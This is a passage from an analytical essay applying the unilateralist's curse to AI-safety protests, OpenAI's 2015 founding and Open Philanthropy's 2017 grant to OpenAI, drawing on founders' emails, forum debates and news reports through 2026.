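The estimates were not independent, though, because these readers had absorbed the same articles and largely the same worries about seeming strange. If half of the variance in their errors comes from a shared source, the chance that at least one of ten acts on a picket worth −1 drops from 82% to about 54%. Shared errors also make the majority's verdict weaker evidence, and insiders have themselves suspected a shared bias. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, mentions a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts whose main complaints about their own community included that it was too insular.

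The curse is also milder for protests because a bad one can be followed by a better one, and a small picket has some value as a trial. The main reply is the commenter's worry that the first protest sets the tone. If it settles how the public sees the cause, a bad first protest also harms later organisers.

Finally, a protest works only if it persuades people. One person can publish a dangerous formula whether or not anyone agrees, but a picketer cannot pause AI development alone, and anyone the picket convinces gets to weigh the matter again. The need to persuade does little to prevent the harms that the commenter feared, however, since a foolish protest can embarrass its allies without persuading anyone.

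These considerations support a slow march much more than they support some of the other items on the proposer's list. A few people can sabotage a data centre without persuading anyone in advance, and the sabotage cannot be undone, so the curse applies to it almost as fully as to the HIV example. The commenter grouped the marches with sabotage in warning about "these types of disruption", and so was too harsh on the marches.

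His practical advice holds up better. The engineer had done part of what the principle of conformity requires by announcing his plan and inviting objections, much as Leahy did with his copy of GPT-2. Unlike Leahy, he kept planning after people objected.

### The examples people learn from

Effective altruists may have found the objection natural partly because of how they learn the idea. In the first example in the EA Forum primer, ten biologists have sequenced the smallpox genome. Publishing it would help with treatments and vaccines but could also help a terrorist. Nine oppose publishing it, but the tenth does so anyway. In the next example, a person sets himself on fire in front of the White House with a sign warning about AI risk. The writer thinks this could well do net harm by making AI safety look fanatical, though it has a slim chance of prompting something useful.

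The genome does its damage regardless of public opinion, but the protester's death affects policy only through how the public responds to it. This difference matters for a picket, because a reader who learns the curse from the genome example can easily assume that a protest's consequences are also fixed, which is doubtful.

The primer does discuss labs, in its stories about four organisations, and its other examples concern funders and people hiring safety researchers. But in a passage on the drawbacks of caution, the writer remarks that if people always deferred to the consensus, nobody would ever found a startup. The writer thus uses founders as a reason not to take the curse too far. These examples show what the writer chose to emphasise, but establishing how often people invoke the curse against protesters or against labs would take a count, which the writer does not supply.

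### The protests that followed

Protests went ahead despite the warnings. On 29 September 2023 people gathered at Meta's building in San Francisco to oppose "irreversible proliferation", meaning the release of model weights. Such a release is itself the kind of step the unilateralist's curse describes. In *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, Elmore, who organised protests for a pause, and Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, debated with jacobjacob whether protests like this one were wise.

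A critic on the EA Forum made a more specific complaint about Elmore's protest at OpenAI in February 2024. The company had removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy and was taking the Pentagon as a client. Elmore's announcement at first confused the usage policy with the company's charter. She corrected this, but the critic objected that the new version still led readers to imagine weapons work, when the known projects were open-source cybersecurity tools and talks about preventing suicide among veterans. He had raised this with her before the protest, and he now wanted stronger norms around unilateral actions.

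In *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, Elmore called the demand for community-level mechanisms silly. She said she had made an unfortunate mistake, felt terrible and tried hard to fix it, and would have her first employee check all future communications. That remedy fits the mistake, because the critic had found a misleading sentence, which one careful reader can catch. Preventing it doesn't require giving the whole movement a say over who may protest. By early 2026 OpenAI had replaced Anthropic as the supplier of AI for the US military's classified systems. That supports the protesters' suspicion about where the company was heading, but it doesn't make the 2024 announcement accurate.

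The protests stayed small for some time. One organiser put attendance in San Francisco at 25 to 40 people. In 2025 some activists turned to hunger strikes. In *Activists launch hunger strikes outside DeepMind and Anthropic offices*, midian182 reported that one had gone over a week without food outside Anthropic's San Francisco offices.

The London march of 28 February 2026 was much larger. PauseAI (2026), a campaign group founded in 2023, counted more than 300 people walking from OpenAI's office to Google's and Meta's, and claimed it was the largest protest yet to focus on AI. The marchers wanted the heads of the leading AI companies to publicly support a pause. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* also reports a peak of about 300, and says a co-organiser, Pull the Plug, put the day's total at 500. A PauseAI protest the summer before had attracted a few dozen.

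Crowd estimates for San Francisco vary more. On 21 March 2026 a group called Stop the AI Race marched to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Campbell's *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (2026) reported dozens of protesters, while the organiser, Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, claimed nearly 200. For the group's next march, on 11 July, Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026) reports about 400 protesters, and Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* reports over 200, citing a local newspaper. At both marches the group had a single demand, that the head of every major lab commit to pausing frontier development if every other major lab credibly does the same. Because this demand doesn't ask any company to stop alone, it avoids the problem that the 2023 proposer thought the commenter had in mind.

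Growth then stalled. On 17 September 2026 the group held a weekday march, called at short notice, to ask San Francisco's mayor to declare a local AI emergency. In *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, Torrez (2026) counted about two dozen people. On 14 November, according to Zougla's *Σαν Φρανσίσκο* (2026), about 150 people outside OpenAI called for a treaty between the United States and China banning AI that surpasses human abilities, and the organisers had announced rallies in about 20 cities.

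### Evidence on whether they helped or harmed

The 2023 commenter expected companies and their engineers to harden their positions, but there is little sign that they have hardened or softened. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in an interview that he would support a pause if everyone else paused too. Stop The AI Race points out that this had been the main demand of its protest at his company in September 2025. The timing is consistent with the protest having influenced him, but he may have already held this view, and the remark committed him to nothing. Financial Express reported that, as of July, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had directly responded to the group. Some of that month's marchers worked in AI.

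He also feared that protest would give people the wrong idea of the problem. In London the speakers from PauseAI talked about existential risk, but many marchers cared more about data centres, water use or the theft of artists' work. In San Francisco, Trazzi told supporters to expect about half the crowd to come from such groups. Whether this is harmful depends on one's goals. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, worries that a poorly run popular movement would squander the field's expert credibility and drop extinction from its agenda. Organisers reply that a pause needs far more people than the few who worry mainly about extinction. A narrow demand can also attract outsiders. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, wrote that he would have stayed away from a march about AI being bad in general, but went because the conditional demand impressed him.

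The gravest harm that anyone has linked to the movement is violence, which the commenter did not list. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* relays a report of an alleged threat to the company from a man previously associated with Stop AI, another protest group. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a twenty-year-old outside the company's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. He had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI and Stop AI have both condemned violence.

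The messages show that the suspect had been in contact with PauseAI's supporters, but not that a march or anything he read there led him to attack. Alarm about AI also has many other sources, including a warning of severe risk that Altman himself signed. Transformer argues that organised politics gives angry people something better to do, and notes that decades of climate activism have not led to the attacks on oil executives one might have expected, though this is only an analogy. Still, an arson attack fits the model of the curse far better than a picket does, because it needs no one's agreement and cannot be undone. As more people come to believe that AI may kill everyone, more of them could make that mistake, whether they first heard the claim from a protester or a chief executive.

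There is little evidence about the protests' overall effect. When pressed for proof that small protests do more good than harm, one defender admitted that no good dataset exists and that nobody will ever establish causation by experiment. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, a participant's account, describes a protest that built solidarity but drew limited outside attention.

The most careful comparison is with European protests against genetically modified crops. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to the crops rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. From 1999 to 2002, Europe had a de facto moratorium on new approvals. The researcher, who had joined several AI protests, found no demonstration in those years with tens of thousands of people, so small actions can be enough. But mad cow disease was frightening the public at the same time, and the activists had allies in government.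 The researcher thought that AI protesters lacked such allies, that campaigns aimed directly at AI firms were unlikely to stop development, and that confrontation risked alienating sympathisers inside the labs.

Opinion within the movement has shifted since 2023. Nate Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's institute, spoke at the March 2026 protest in San Francisco, and an EA Forum post, *You should come to the AI protest*, urged readers to attend a march for a conditional pause. Someone who applied the principle of conformity by imagining a vote among these readers might now get a different answer. This shift does not vindicate the 2023 picket, which had no demand when it was announced.

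## Founding OpenAI in 2015

OpenAI began with an email that Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, sent to Elon Musk on the evening of 25 May 2015. Altman wrote that he had been thinking about whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that he thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", and Musk replied two hours later that the idea was probably worth a conversation.

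Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made the exchange public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects it along with emails that OpenAI published itself. The emails record what the founders told one another at the time, which is better evidence of their reasons than what they told a court eleven years later.

### The plan

On 24 June Altman sent Musk an outline for the lab. It would try to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", since a future in which many people held the technology seemed safest to him. Seven to ten researchers would start the work. A foundation would own the results and use them for the good of the world, and where it was unclear what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Altman also planned a letter about regulating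 AI, but he wanted to hold it back until the lab was going, partly because he expected more people to support it by then. Musk answered, "Agree on all".

By November the proposed board had shrunk to Altman, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, a prominent Google researcher they were recruiting, with two outsiders to join later. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. The rule applied to releasing such technology but not to building it, a distinction OpenAI later made with GPT-2 and GPT-3.

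Musk thought the $100 million in the draft announcement would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He told his colleagues to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not.

On 8 December, three days before the launch, Altman and Musk swapped drafts of the announcement's opening. Both versions describe a non-profit company that wants to advance "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity, without needing to make money. Musk's draft adds that the power of this intelligence should not be "overly concentrated", and Altman's says it should not be in the hands of the few. Musk reminded Altman that the whole point of the release was to attract top talent.

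Both drafts open with a promise to do well, but neither opening mentions Google or the belief that AI was inevitable. In private, the case for the lab was that nobody could stop AI, that Google would get there first if no one else did, and that the new group would handle it better.

### Who was asked and who objected

Altman sounded out Musk first, and they then consulted mainly the people they hoped to hire. One reader of the emails complained that the founders never seem to have held a meeting to think the matter through. Another thought this unfair, since Altman and Musk had both read *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of very capable AI, and had each met Bostrom at least once in 2015. Bostrom was also the first author of the working paper on the unilateralist's curse, which was two years old by then.

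Google's leaders resisted the founding of OpenAI, mostly because it was hiring their staff. In testimony quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, Musk said that the Google founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's London AI lab DeepMind, "did everything they could" to keep Sutskever, and that the hire ended his friendship with Page. On launch day Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone large counter-offers. The next day OpenAI raised the founding researchers' salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked each to promise to ignore rival offers. Google's anger at losing staff is little evidence about whether founding OpenAI was a good idea.

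Hassabis also made a substantive objection on 2 January 2016, three weeks after the launch, when he wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI was no panacea for the safety problem and that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous". He attached a critical essay, *Should AI Be Open?*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, and asked for counter-arguments. The sender's name was blacked out in earlier publications of the email, but Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the trial version, which includes Hassabis's signature.

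Musk passed the message to his co-founders, and Sutskever replied within the hour. He summarised the risk described in the essay as a hard takeoff, meaning a very sudden jump in an AI's abilities. If a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. Sutskever did not dispute this, and answered that the lab should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said that "open" meant everyone should share the benefits, and that sharing the science was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

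The founders took Hassabis's objection seriously enough to plan for it, but it came too late to affect their decision to found the lab, and he criticized the lab's openness rather than its existence. He also ran the company that OpenAI wanted to beat, so anyone applying the principle of conformity would have needed to hear from people with less at stake.

### Hoffman's essay and the comment about the curse

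One such person was the blogger Ben Hoffman, whose essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017) appeared shortly after Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI its largest grant ever. Hoffman argued that if OpenAI's research led towards superintelligence, its existence made an arms race with DeepMind more likely. In his view, DeepMind had been far enough ahead to stop and check its work when it came near something dangerous. With a credible rival close behind, each team would be tempted to skip safety steps, and the other would notice and hurry too. He also argued that by publishing its results, OpenAI helped create further rivals, some of whom might care less about safety. If the research had nothing to do with superintelligence, which Hoffman thought more likely, OpenAI was still drawing money and talent away from people who worked on the problem directly.

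Hoffman reported that he had discussed this with many people who worried about AI risk. They often tried to construct the best case for OpenAI, but he found nobody willing to claim as their own opinion that the lab "as conceived was a good idea". This is close to the vote recommended under the principle of conformity, although Hoffman asked his own acquaintances, and did so after OpenAI was founded. Machine-learning researchers would probably have voted differently.

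The unilateralist's curse came up in the LessWrong discussion during an exchange about violence against AI researchers. One reader knew someone in a leading machine-learning group who worried less about superintelligence than about "getting murdered by rationalists", meaning members of the community around the site. Another participant begged anyone considering vigilante violence not to commit it. A user named Vaniver brought up the curse, saying that if you are thinking of doing something that "burns a commons" and notice that nobody has done it yet, you are probably overestimating the benefits or underestimating the costs. An anonymous programmer called the reference "spot-on". He said that members of the community had threatened to kill him if his AI project became too capable, and he blamed a habit of justifying a murder by imagining that it would save the world. Another reader asked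 him for names and evidence, but he declined, so his story remains unconfirmed.

Vaniver was therefore addressing people who might attack the builders, and he was right to. Killing a researcher fits the model as closely as arson does, and it would damage the cause for everyone who shares it.

His wording would also have suited the subject of the essay above it, but critics of the founders in the thread gave other explanations. One blamed Musk's entrepreneurial bias for action and his high status, which made people uncomfortable telling him he was wrong. That criticizes his temperament, which is a separate problem from the curse. The thread is at most weak evidence that people apply the curse one-sidedly, because someone warning against murder doesn't also need to discuss start-ups.

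### "Someone else will build it"

In his email, Altman gave the defence that nearly every later founder has used. The following analysis applies the model of the curse to that defence, though neither the founders nor Hoffman argued in these terms.

If nobody else would have started a serious rival to Google, the founder's choice determined whether there would be one, like the choice of the scientist who mentions the HIV variant at a conference. Under the principle of conformity, the founder should then discount his optimism.

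Now suppose that somebody else would have done it. In the original model the extra act would then make no difference, but a second lab can make the technology arrive sooner and can change who builds it. Let T be the number of years by which founding the lab brings powerful AI forward, c the harm from losing one year of preparation, and b the benefit of having this builder instead of the likely alternative. Founding is then worthwhile only if

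b > c × T

If others are close behind, then T, the time by which a founder brings AI forward, is small. But this provides no evidence about b, how much better the founder would be than the alternative. A founder who brings AI forward by two years has to be enough better than the alternative to outweigh two years of lost preparation. The promise to be first is also in tension with the promise not to speed up AI, since anyone who wins by a wide margin has brought AI forward by a lot.

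The founder has to estimate all of these quantities, and his errors can add up. Suppose he must judge whether AI is unstoppable, how close the rivals are, and how much more careful he would be, and each judgement has an independent error with the usual standard deviation of 1. The combined error then has a standard deviation of about 1.7. If founding the lab is really worth −1, a single would-be founder wrongly goes ahead 28% of the time, compared with 16% for a single judgement. With five would-be founders, the chance that at least one does so is 81%, compared with 58%. In practice these people's errors were correlated, because they had read the same books and knew one another, and that lowers the figure for the group. But the calculation illustrates why a founder should be more cautious when his case depends on many claims, even if each is plausible.

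Paul Christiano, an OpenAI researcher who was once Hoffman's housemate, replied in a comment on Hoffman's blog. He agreed that coordination is generally harder among N+1 groups than among N, but thought it nearly as plausible that one more group would help, if it meant well enough. He suggested that they really disagreed about whether OpenAI would be more committed than the others to making AI go well. He asked Hoffman to imagine being in Musk's position and believing that Google and DeepMind were likely to do something destructive, and asked whether he would leave it to them and hope for the best merely because an extra player makes things worse, all else equal.

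The question is fair, but it assumes Musk was right about Google, and his belief is one of the estimates that the curse gives reason to doubt. Hassabis thought OpenAI was the dangerous one. Each side had a flattering view of how careful it was, and the emails contain hardly any evidence for Musk's view beyond his own judgment of the people involved.

In a LessWrong discussion in 2021, a critic of Musk's decision to help found OpenAI said that OpenAI had raised the reading on an "AI-arms-race-o'meter". Another participant answered that the race had long been out of control, with no one knowing all the competitors, and asked whether OpenAI's announcement of GPT-3 in 2020 was any different from DeepMind's announcement of its Go program, AlphaGo, in 2016. The critic conceded that if an arms race had been inevitable, founding OpenAI might not have been bad. He also said he did not prefer DeepMind,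 and that if OpenAI had come first and Musk had then founded DeepMind, that would have been about as bad or slightly worse.

He said OpenAI had spread the view that researchers ought to publish everything, had made two leading labs where there had been one, and had shown other companies, through its published work on scaling, that larger models were worth paying for. He thought all this would presumably have happened eventually, and that OpenAI "made it happen faster". Asked whether the meter was literal, he said that as far as he knew nobody was tracking the race quantitatively. The whole dispute depends on the size of T, which is therefore left to guesswork.

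Another defender thought openness could calm a race, because a lab whose rival always publishes knows it will never be more than weeks or months behind, and so has time to think about safety. He compared this to the inspections under the American and Russian arms treaties. The critic replied that the leading labs could share results with each other when the time came, whereas publishing to the whole world brings in new contenders. The treaty comparison favours the critic, since those inspections informed the two governments without helping other countries build missiles.

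### What followed

According to OpenAI's account, reported by Fortune (2024), Musk gave the non-profit under $45 million and everyone else together gave more than $90 million, far short of the $1 billion announced. In 2017, while working on a program to play the video game Dota, the researchers found that they needed far more computing power than they had imagined. In a message that July, which OpenAI has published, Sutskever said hardware spending would have to grow exponentially every year, though he thought general AI might ultimately cost less than $10 billion in hardware. In another email, Musk wrote that the project needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

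OpenAI chose to raise billions of dollars and later changed to a for-profit structure, which bears on b. In December 2015 the founders' main evidence that they would be better than Google was that they had no obligation to make money, but they could not keep that promise and raise the money they needed to stay in the race. A founder's advantage in care can shrink in this way, while any shortening of the timeline he has caused is permanent. OpenAI may have kept other good qualities, and it did employ safety researchers of Christiano's standing, though the critic in the 2021 discussion pointed out that several of them might have found jobs at DeepMind instead.

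The number of competitors also grew. WSOC-TV's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*, a report on the end of the trial in May 2026, put OpenAI's value at $852 billion and noted that seven former OpenAI leaders had formed Anthropic and that Musk had his own AI company, xAI, by then part of SpaceX. OpenAI, intended as a counterweight to Google, had thus supplied founders for at least two more labs. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not decide whether Altman had betrayed OpenAI's original purpose. Musk said he would appeal.

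Google is under pressure too. In February 2026 Hassabis told Fortune, "If we don't disrupt ourselves, someone else will" (*How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma*, 2026). Two months later he told Fortune (2026) of a "gnawing feeling" that getting general AI "safely over the line" mattered far more than the commercial race, and he expected this to be very hard. Both remarks fit Hoffman's prediction that a close rival would make it harder for DeepMind to take its time.

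None of this establishes that OpenAI caused the race. Commenters on Hoffman's blog pointed out in 2017 that Facebook's AI lab, Google Brain, Microsoft and Baidu had all been doing serious research before OpenAI existed. One commenter, Andrew Schreiber, argued that AlphaGo had done far more than OpenAI to start an arms race. AlphaGo had beaten the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one, then won sixty out of sixty games against other professionals. Go matters more to Korean, Japanese and Chinese culture than chess does in the West, and Schreiber thought those countries' governments would not let a London lab humiliate their players again.

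Hoffman accepted that he might have overrated DeepMind. In a footnote to one of his replies, he also supposed that OpenAI's researchers would have been doing AI research somewhere else. The emails support him on that, and at least at first, OpenAI was recruiting existing talent more than it was creating new talent. When Greg Brockman, one of the founders, reviewed salaries in February 2016, he listed one colleague with an offer from DeepMind, another with a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook, and a recruit whom Google was already paying $165,000 plus $600,000 a year in stock.

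Finding T would require knowing when someone else would have trained models on the scale of GPT-3, whether another company would have released a chatbot to the public, and how carefully Google would have behaved without a competitor chasing it. No one can observe what would have happened, and the companies best placed to estimate it have reason to slant their answers. The record does show more AI developers, much more money, and OpenAI's loss of the non-profit form that was supposed to set it apart. These facts are compatible with a T of several years or a few months.

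### One lab alone

In court, Musk relied heavily on the defence that DeepMind already existed. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he testified that in 2015 Google had all the money, all the computers and all the talent for AI. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, agreed when a lawyer suggested that Google had been by far the dominant player in machine learning around that time. Musk also traced OpenAI's origin to a conversation in which, as Fortune (2026) reported, Page called him a "specieist" for putting humanity's survival above that of AI. This story served Musk's interests, since his suit depended on OpenAI having had a noble purpose, but he had expressed the same fear long before he sued. In February 2016 he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that a victory for its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy would be really bad news.

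If this is right, the founders didn't start anything the world could otherwise have avoided, because DeepMind had already acted unilaterally. On this view, one more lab would limit the damage if DeepMind's work went wrong. Brockman wrote in March 2016 that if many agents had about the same capabilities, "they could keep any one bad actor in check".

For accidents, the model of the curse implies the opposite. If one lab has a 16% chance of wrongly taking a dangerous step, two equally careful labs with independent errors have a 29% chance that at least one of them takes it. Adding the second lab would leave the risk unchanged only if rivalry cut each lab's chance to about 8%. Outside scrutiny might achieve that, but Hoffman argues that rivalry makes each lab hurry, which would raise the chance.

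The defence therefore has to rest on a different harm, which is that a single lab could succeed perfectly and still use its AI to rule everybody else. This danger comes from power and values, which the model leaves out, rather than from an error of estimation. A second lab may well reduce it. People can have coherent reasons to found a rival lab or to object to one, depending on whether they fear tyranny or accidents more.

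Even so, the founders overstated how close the world was to having only one lab. Google was dominant but not alone, and Christiano, defending OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that a monopoly on AI development had "always been extremely remote". He was arguing that openness did little harm, but if he was right, the danger that OpenAI was supposed to avert was also much smaller.

The founders had started OpenAI out of worry that Hassabis might rule the world, and within two years of the launch they were making the same charge about one another. In September 2017 Sutskever wrote to Musk that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", that Musk feared Hassabis might create one, and that it would therefore be a bad idea to give OpenAI a structure in which Musk could become a dictator.

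### Races that were not there

Altman described the OpenAI project as a "Manhattan Project for AI". The original Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany, which turned out not to be competing. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in favour of an American programme because they feared a German bomb. The United States eventually spent up to 0.4% of its national income in a year on the work. Hitler had decided against a bomb programme in June 1942, six months before the first chain reaction in Chicago. Joseph Rotblat resigned after a British colleague told him in the autumn of 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter, but the threat of deportation kept him from telling the others why. By one estimate the Manhattan Project brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps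 a decade, though nobody can test that estimate, or any estimate of OpenAI's effect, by rerunning history.

In the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by about 1960, enough to destroy most of the American bomber fleet on the ground. Daniel Ellsberg, who would later leak the Pentagon Papers, worked seventy-hour weeks on this threat at the RAND Corporation, a military think tank. In 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet total at four missiles, while the United States had about forty. Nikita Khrushchev had been bluffing when he boasted of turning them out like sausages. Ellsberg came to regard his part in this as one of the worst mistakes of his life.

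The Soviet Union made the same kind of error with biological weapons. It assumed that the United States would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning them, and it built the largest biological weapons programme in history, although President Nixon had already ended the American one.

In OpenAI's case, Musk knew far more about his rival, DeepMind, than Szilard knew about Germany. DeepMind was real, employed some of the best researchers in the world, and was open about its aim. Hassabis had told Musk in person that he was working on artificial superintelligence, and according to a commenter on Hoffman's essay, Musk had been an early investor in the company.

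Musk was too pessimistic about OpenAI and, with hindsight, too alarmed about DeepMind's timetable. In February 2016 he thought DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. Sutskever replied that nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked key ideas. At the end of 2018 Musk gave OpenAI a 0% chance of staying relevant beside Google without a dramatic change, adding that humanity's future was "in the hands of Demis". He had stated the principle behind both judgements in 2016, when he wrote that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors".

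Preparing for a competitor who may not exist is sensible advice for a car company, which wastes some effort if it is wrong. In an arms race, the same habit creates the competitor, because the other side sees the effort and responds. The nuclear scientists were arguably right to act on what they knew in 1939, since a German monopoly on the bomb would have been a catastrophe and they could not check whether one was coming. Musk and Altman could have asked Hassabis what he planned, or pressed for rules that applied to Google as well as to themselves. Altman's letter on regulation might have been a start on such rules, but he had put it off until the lab was running.

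## Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, the foundation that gives away Dustin Moskovitz's fortune, granted OpenAI $30 million. Altman had proposed Moskovitz in June 2015 as one of five people who would judge what was good for the world, but that plan lapsed. In 2024 a critic cited the grant as evidence that the leaders of effective altruism warn others about the unilateralist's curse and ignore it themselves.

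### What Open Philanthropy paid for

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) describes a grant of $10 million a year for three years, which OpenAI could spend as it saw fit. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and to press for more analysis of future policy problems and more research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend.

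Open Philanthropy expected its partnership with OpenAI to do more good than the money. It wanted to be close to one of the few organisations that were trying to build transformative AI (roughly, AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did) and already employed top researchers. Relying largely on its technical advisers, it judged that OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. It hoped the partnership would let it make safety research easier and more respectable, and influence policy if powerful AI seemed close. It gave so much partly because it thought that if such AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on events than any group that worked only on reducing risk. According to *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman 2017), the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

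Open Philanthropy named one disagreement with OpenAI, over OpenAI's emphasis at its launch on distributing AI broadly. Open Philanthropy thought this might reduce the risks, or might increase them if institutions needed to keep major breakthroughs secure. The sources for its write-up included Scott Alexander's essay against openness, which Hassabis had sent to Musk. Open Philanthropy believed that OpenAI had since moved towards the cautious view, and it expected some disagreements in future. It did not discuss whether the $30 million grant might make powerful AI arrive sooner, and it thought general support would probably do good even without the partnership. Karnofsky has since said in an interview that faster progress is, other things being equal, bad because it leaves less time to prepare.

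OpenAI had approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and the funder responded with the larger proposal of general support and a board seat. Before deciding, Open Philanthropy talked to OpenAI's leaders, its own technical advisers, and other organisations, including safety groups and AI labs. It disclosed that two of those advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers who lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI's staff reviewed the write-up before publication.

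### Sempere's charge

Nuño Sempere is a forecaster who had become disillusioned with the effective altruism movement but still liked much of its philosophy. His *Unflattering aspects of Effective Altruism* argues that the movement's leaders use worries about the dangers of maximising to constrain ordinary members "in a hypocritical way". He says a member who wants to try something risky alone has to beware of the unilateralist's curse and build consensus. He asks whether Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI is supposed to be an exercise in good judgement or none of his business. He asks the same about Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic and about romantic relationships between grant officers and the people they fund.

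The charge has more force because one funder controls so much of the money. Sempere estimates that Open Philanthropy directs about 90% of the movement's funding. In 2021 it gave $450 million, while Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the other billionaire Sempere names, gave $23 million. An ordinary member who proposes a risky project needs a grant, so she must usually persuade Open Philanthropy, which can fund a risky project without her agreement. Sempere also did not know how someone who thought the funder was making a mistake could be heard.

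Sempere gives no example of Open Philanthropy's staff citing the curse to stop anyone. When he shared the essay on the EA Forum, a reader called JWS objected that it seemed to accuse the leaders of a deliberate strategy. Another reader, Arepo, replied that Sempere was pointing out a mismatch between the funder's conduct and the concerns it professed, which can exist without any plan to deceive. On that reading, the charge resembles the one that Hornbein's remark suggests about LessWrong, and it also depends on an impression of how people talk. Sempere adds a specific decision to compare with that talk, the grant to OpenAI.

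### A thousand buttons or one

Eric Neyman replied on 16 March 2024, in the EA Forum thread on *Unflattering aspects of Effective Altruism* (2024), with two imaginary cases. In the first, you and 999 other smart, thoughtful people each have a button, and all mosquitoes will disappear if anyone presses one. In the second, you have the only button. Neyman argued that the curse applies only in the first case.

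This is the reasoning behind the discounting version of the principle of conformity. If a thousand thoughtful people each have a button and the other 999 have held back, that is evidence that you overestimate the benefit of pressing yours. If you have the only button, other people's inaction is not evidence, and you can act on your ordinary estimate.

Neyman thought Moskovitz had been in the position of the person with the only button. When Open Philanthropy bought its seat on OpenAI's board, he was one of the few billionaires, perhaps the only one, who took an effective altruist approach to philanthropy. He had considered the grant and had the money to make it, so it made sense for him to ask only whether it would do more good than harm. Neyman contrasted him with someone without special resources who considers founding an inflammatory campaign about AI, similar to the animal-rights group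 Direct Action Everywhere. Neyman thought this person has to take into account that many others could have started such a campaign and nobody had.

This is a correct reading of the model. The curse disappears when the formula for the chance that someone acts wrongly includes only one agent. Whether that clears Open Philanthropy depends on how many people could really have acted alone, and on how much risk remains when only one person can.

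### Who else could have made the grant

Other people could have given OpenAI large sums, since Musk and others did. *Elon Musk's courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week* (Delouya, Gold and Maruf, 2026) puts Musk's share at $38 million, not much more than Open Philanthropy's. The board seat also doesn't seem to have been a unique offer. Moskovitz recalled in an EA Forum discussion that major early backers normally get seats, and that Altman's attitude was closer to "would you like to join in on this?" than to selling control for money he badly needed.

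The curse applies only if other people considered the same step and declined, though, so the existence of other rich people isn't enough. Altman had wanted Bill Gates and Pierre Omidyar as governors too, but *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* does not show that he asked either of them for money, or that they refused. Tallinn was also wealthy and cared about AI risk, but it is unclear whether he considered a grant like this one. If all three considered one and declined, Open Philanthropy was one of four and should have required a noticeably higher estimate of the grant's value before making it. If none of them considered one, Neyman is right that Moskovitz was alone.

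The same test should apply to protesters. Almost anyone can start a campaign, but a thousand people who never thought of it provide no evidence against it. Only those who seriously considered the idea and rejected it count. There were certainly more than a handful of them on LessWrong in 2023, since they wrote down their objections. Neyman's contrast therefore still holds, but it is smaller than a thousand to one.

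Moskovitz defends the grant differently. He gave "effectively 0%" probability to OpenAI never having started without it, which is surely right, as OpenAI was already over a year old. He thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have had less money, and would have raised more and created its for-profit company earlier than 2019. He also thought other early backers might have promised more. He hoped that taking part had slowed things down, and doubted that it had sped them up. He had checked old correspondence and talked to Karnofsky, who is not a neutral witness.

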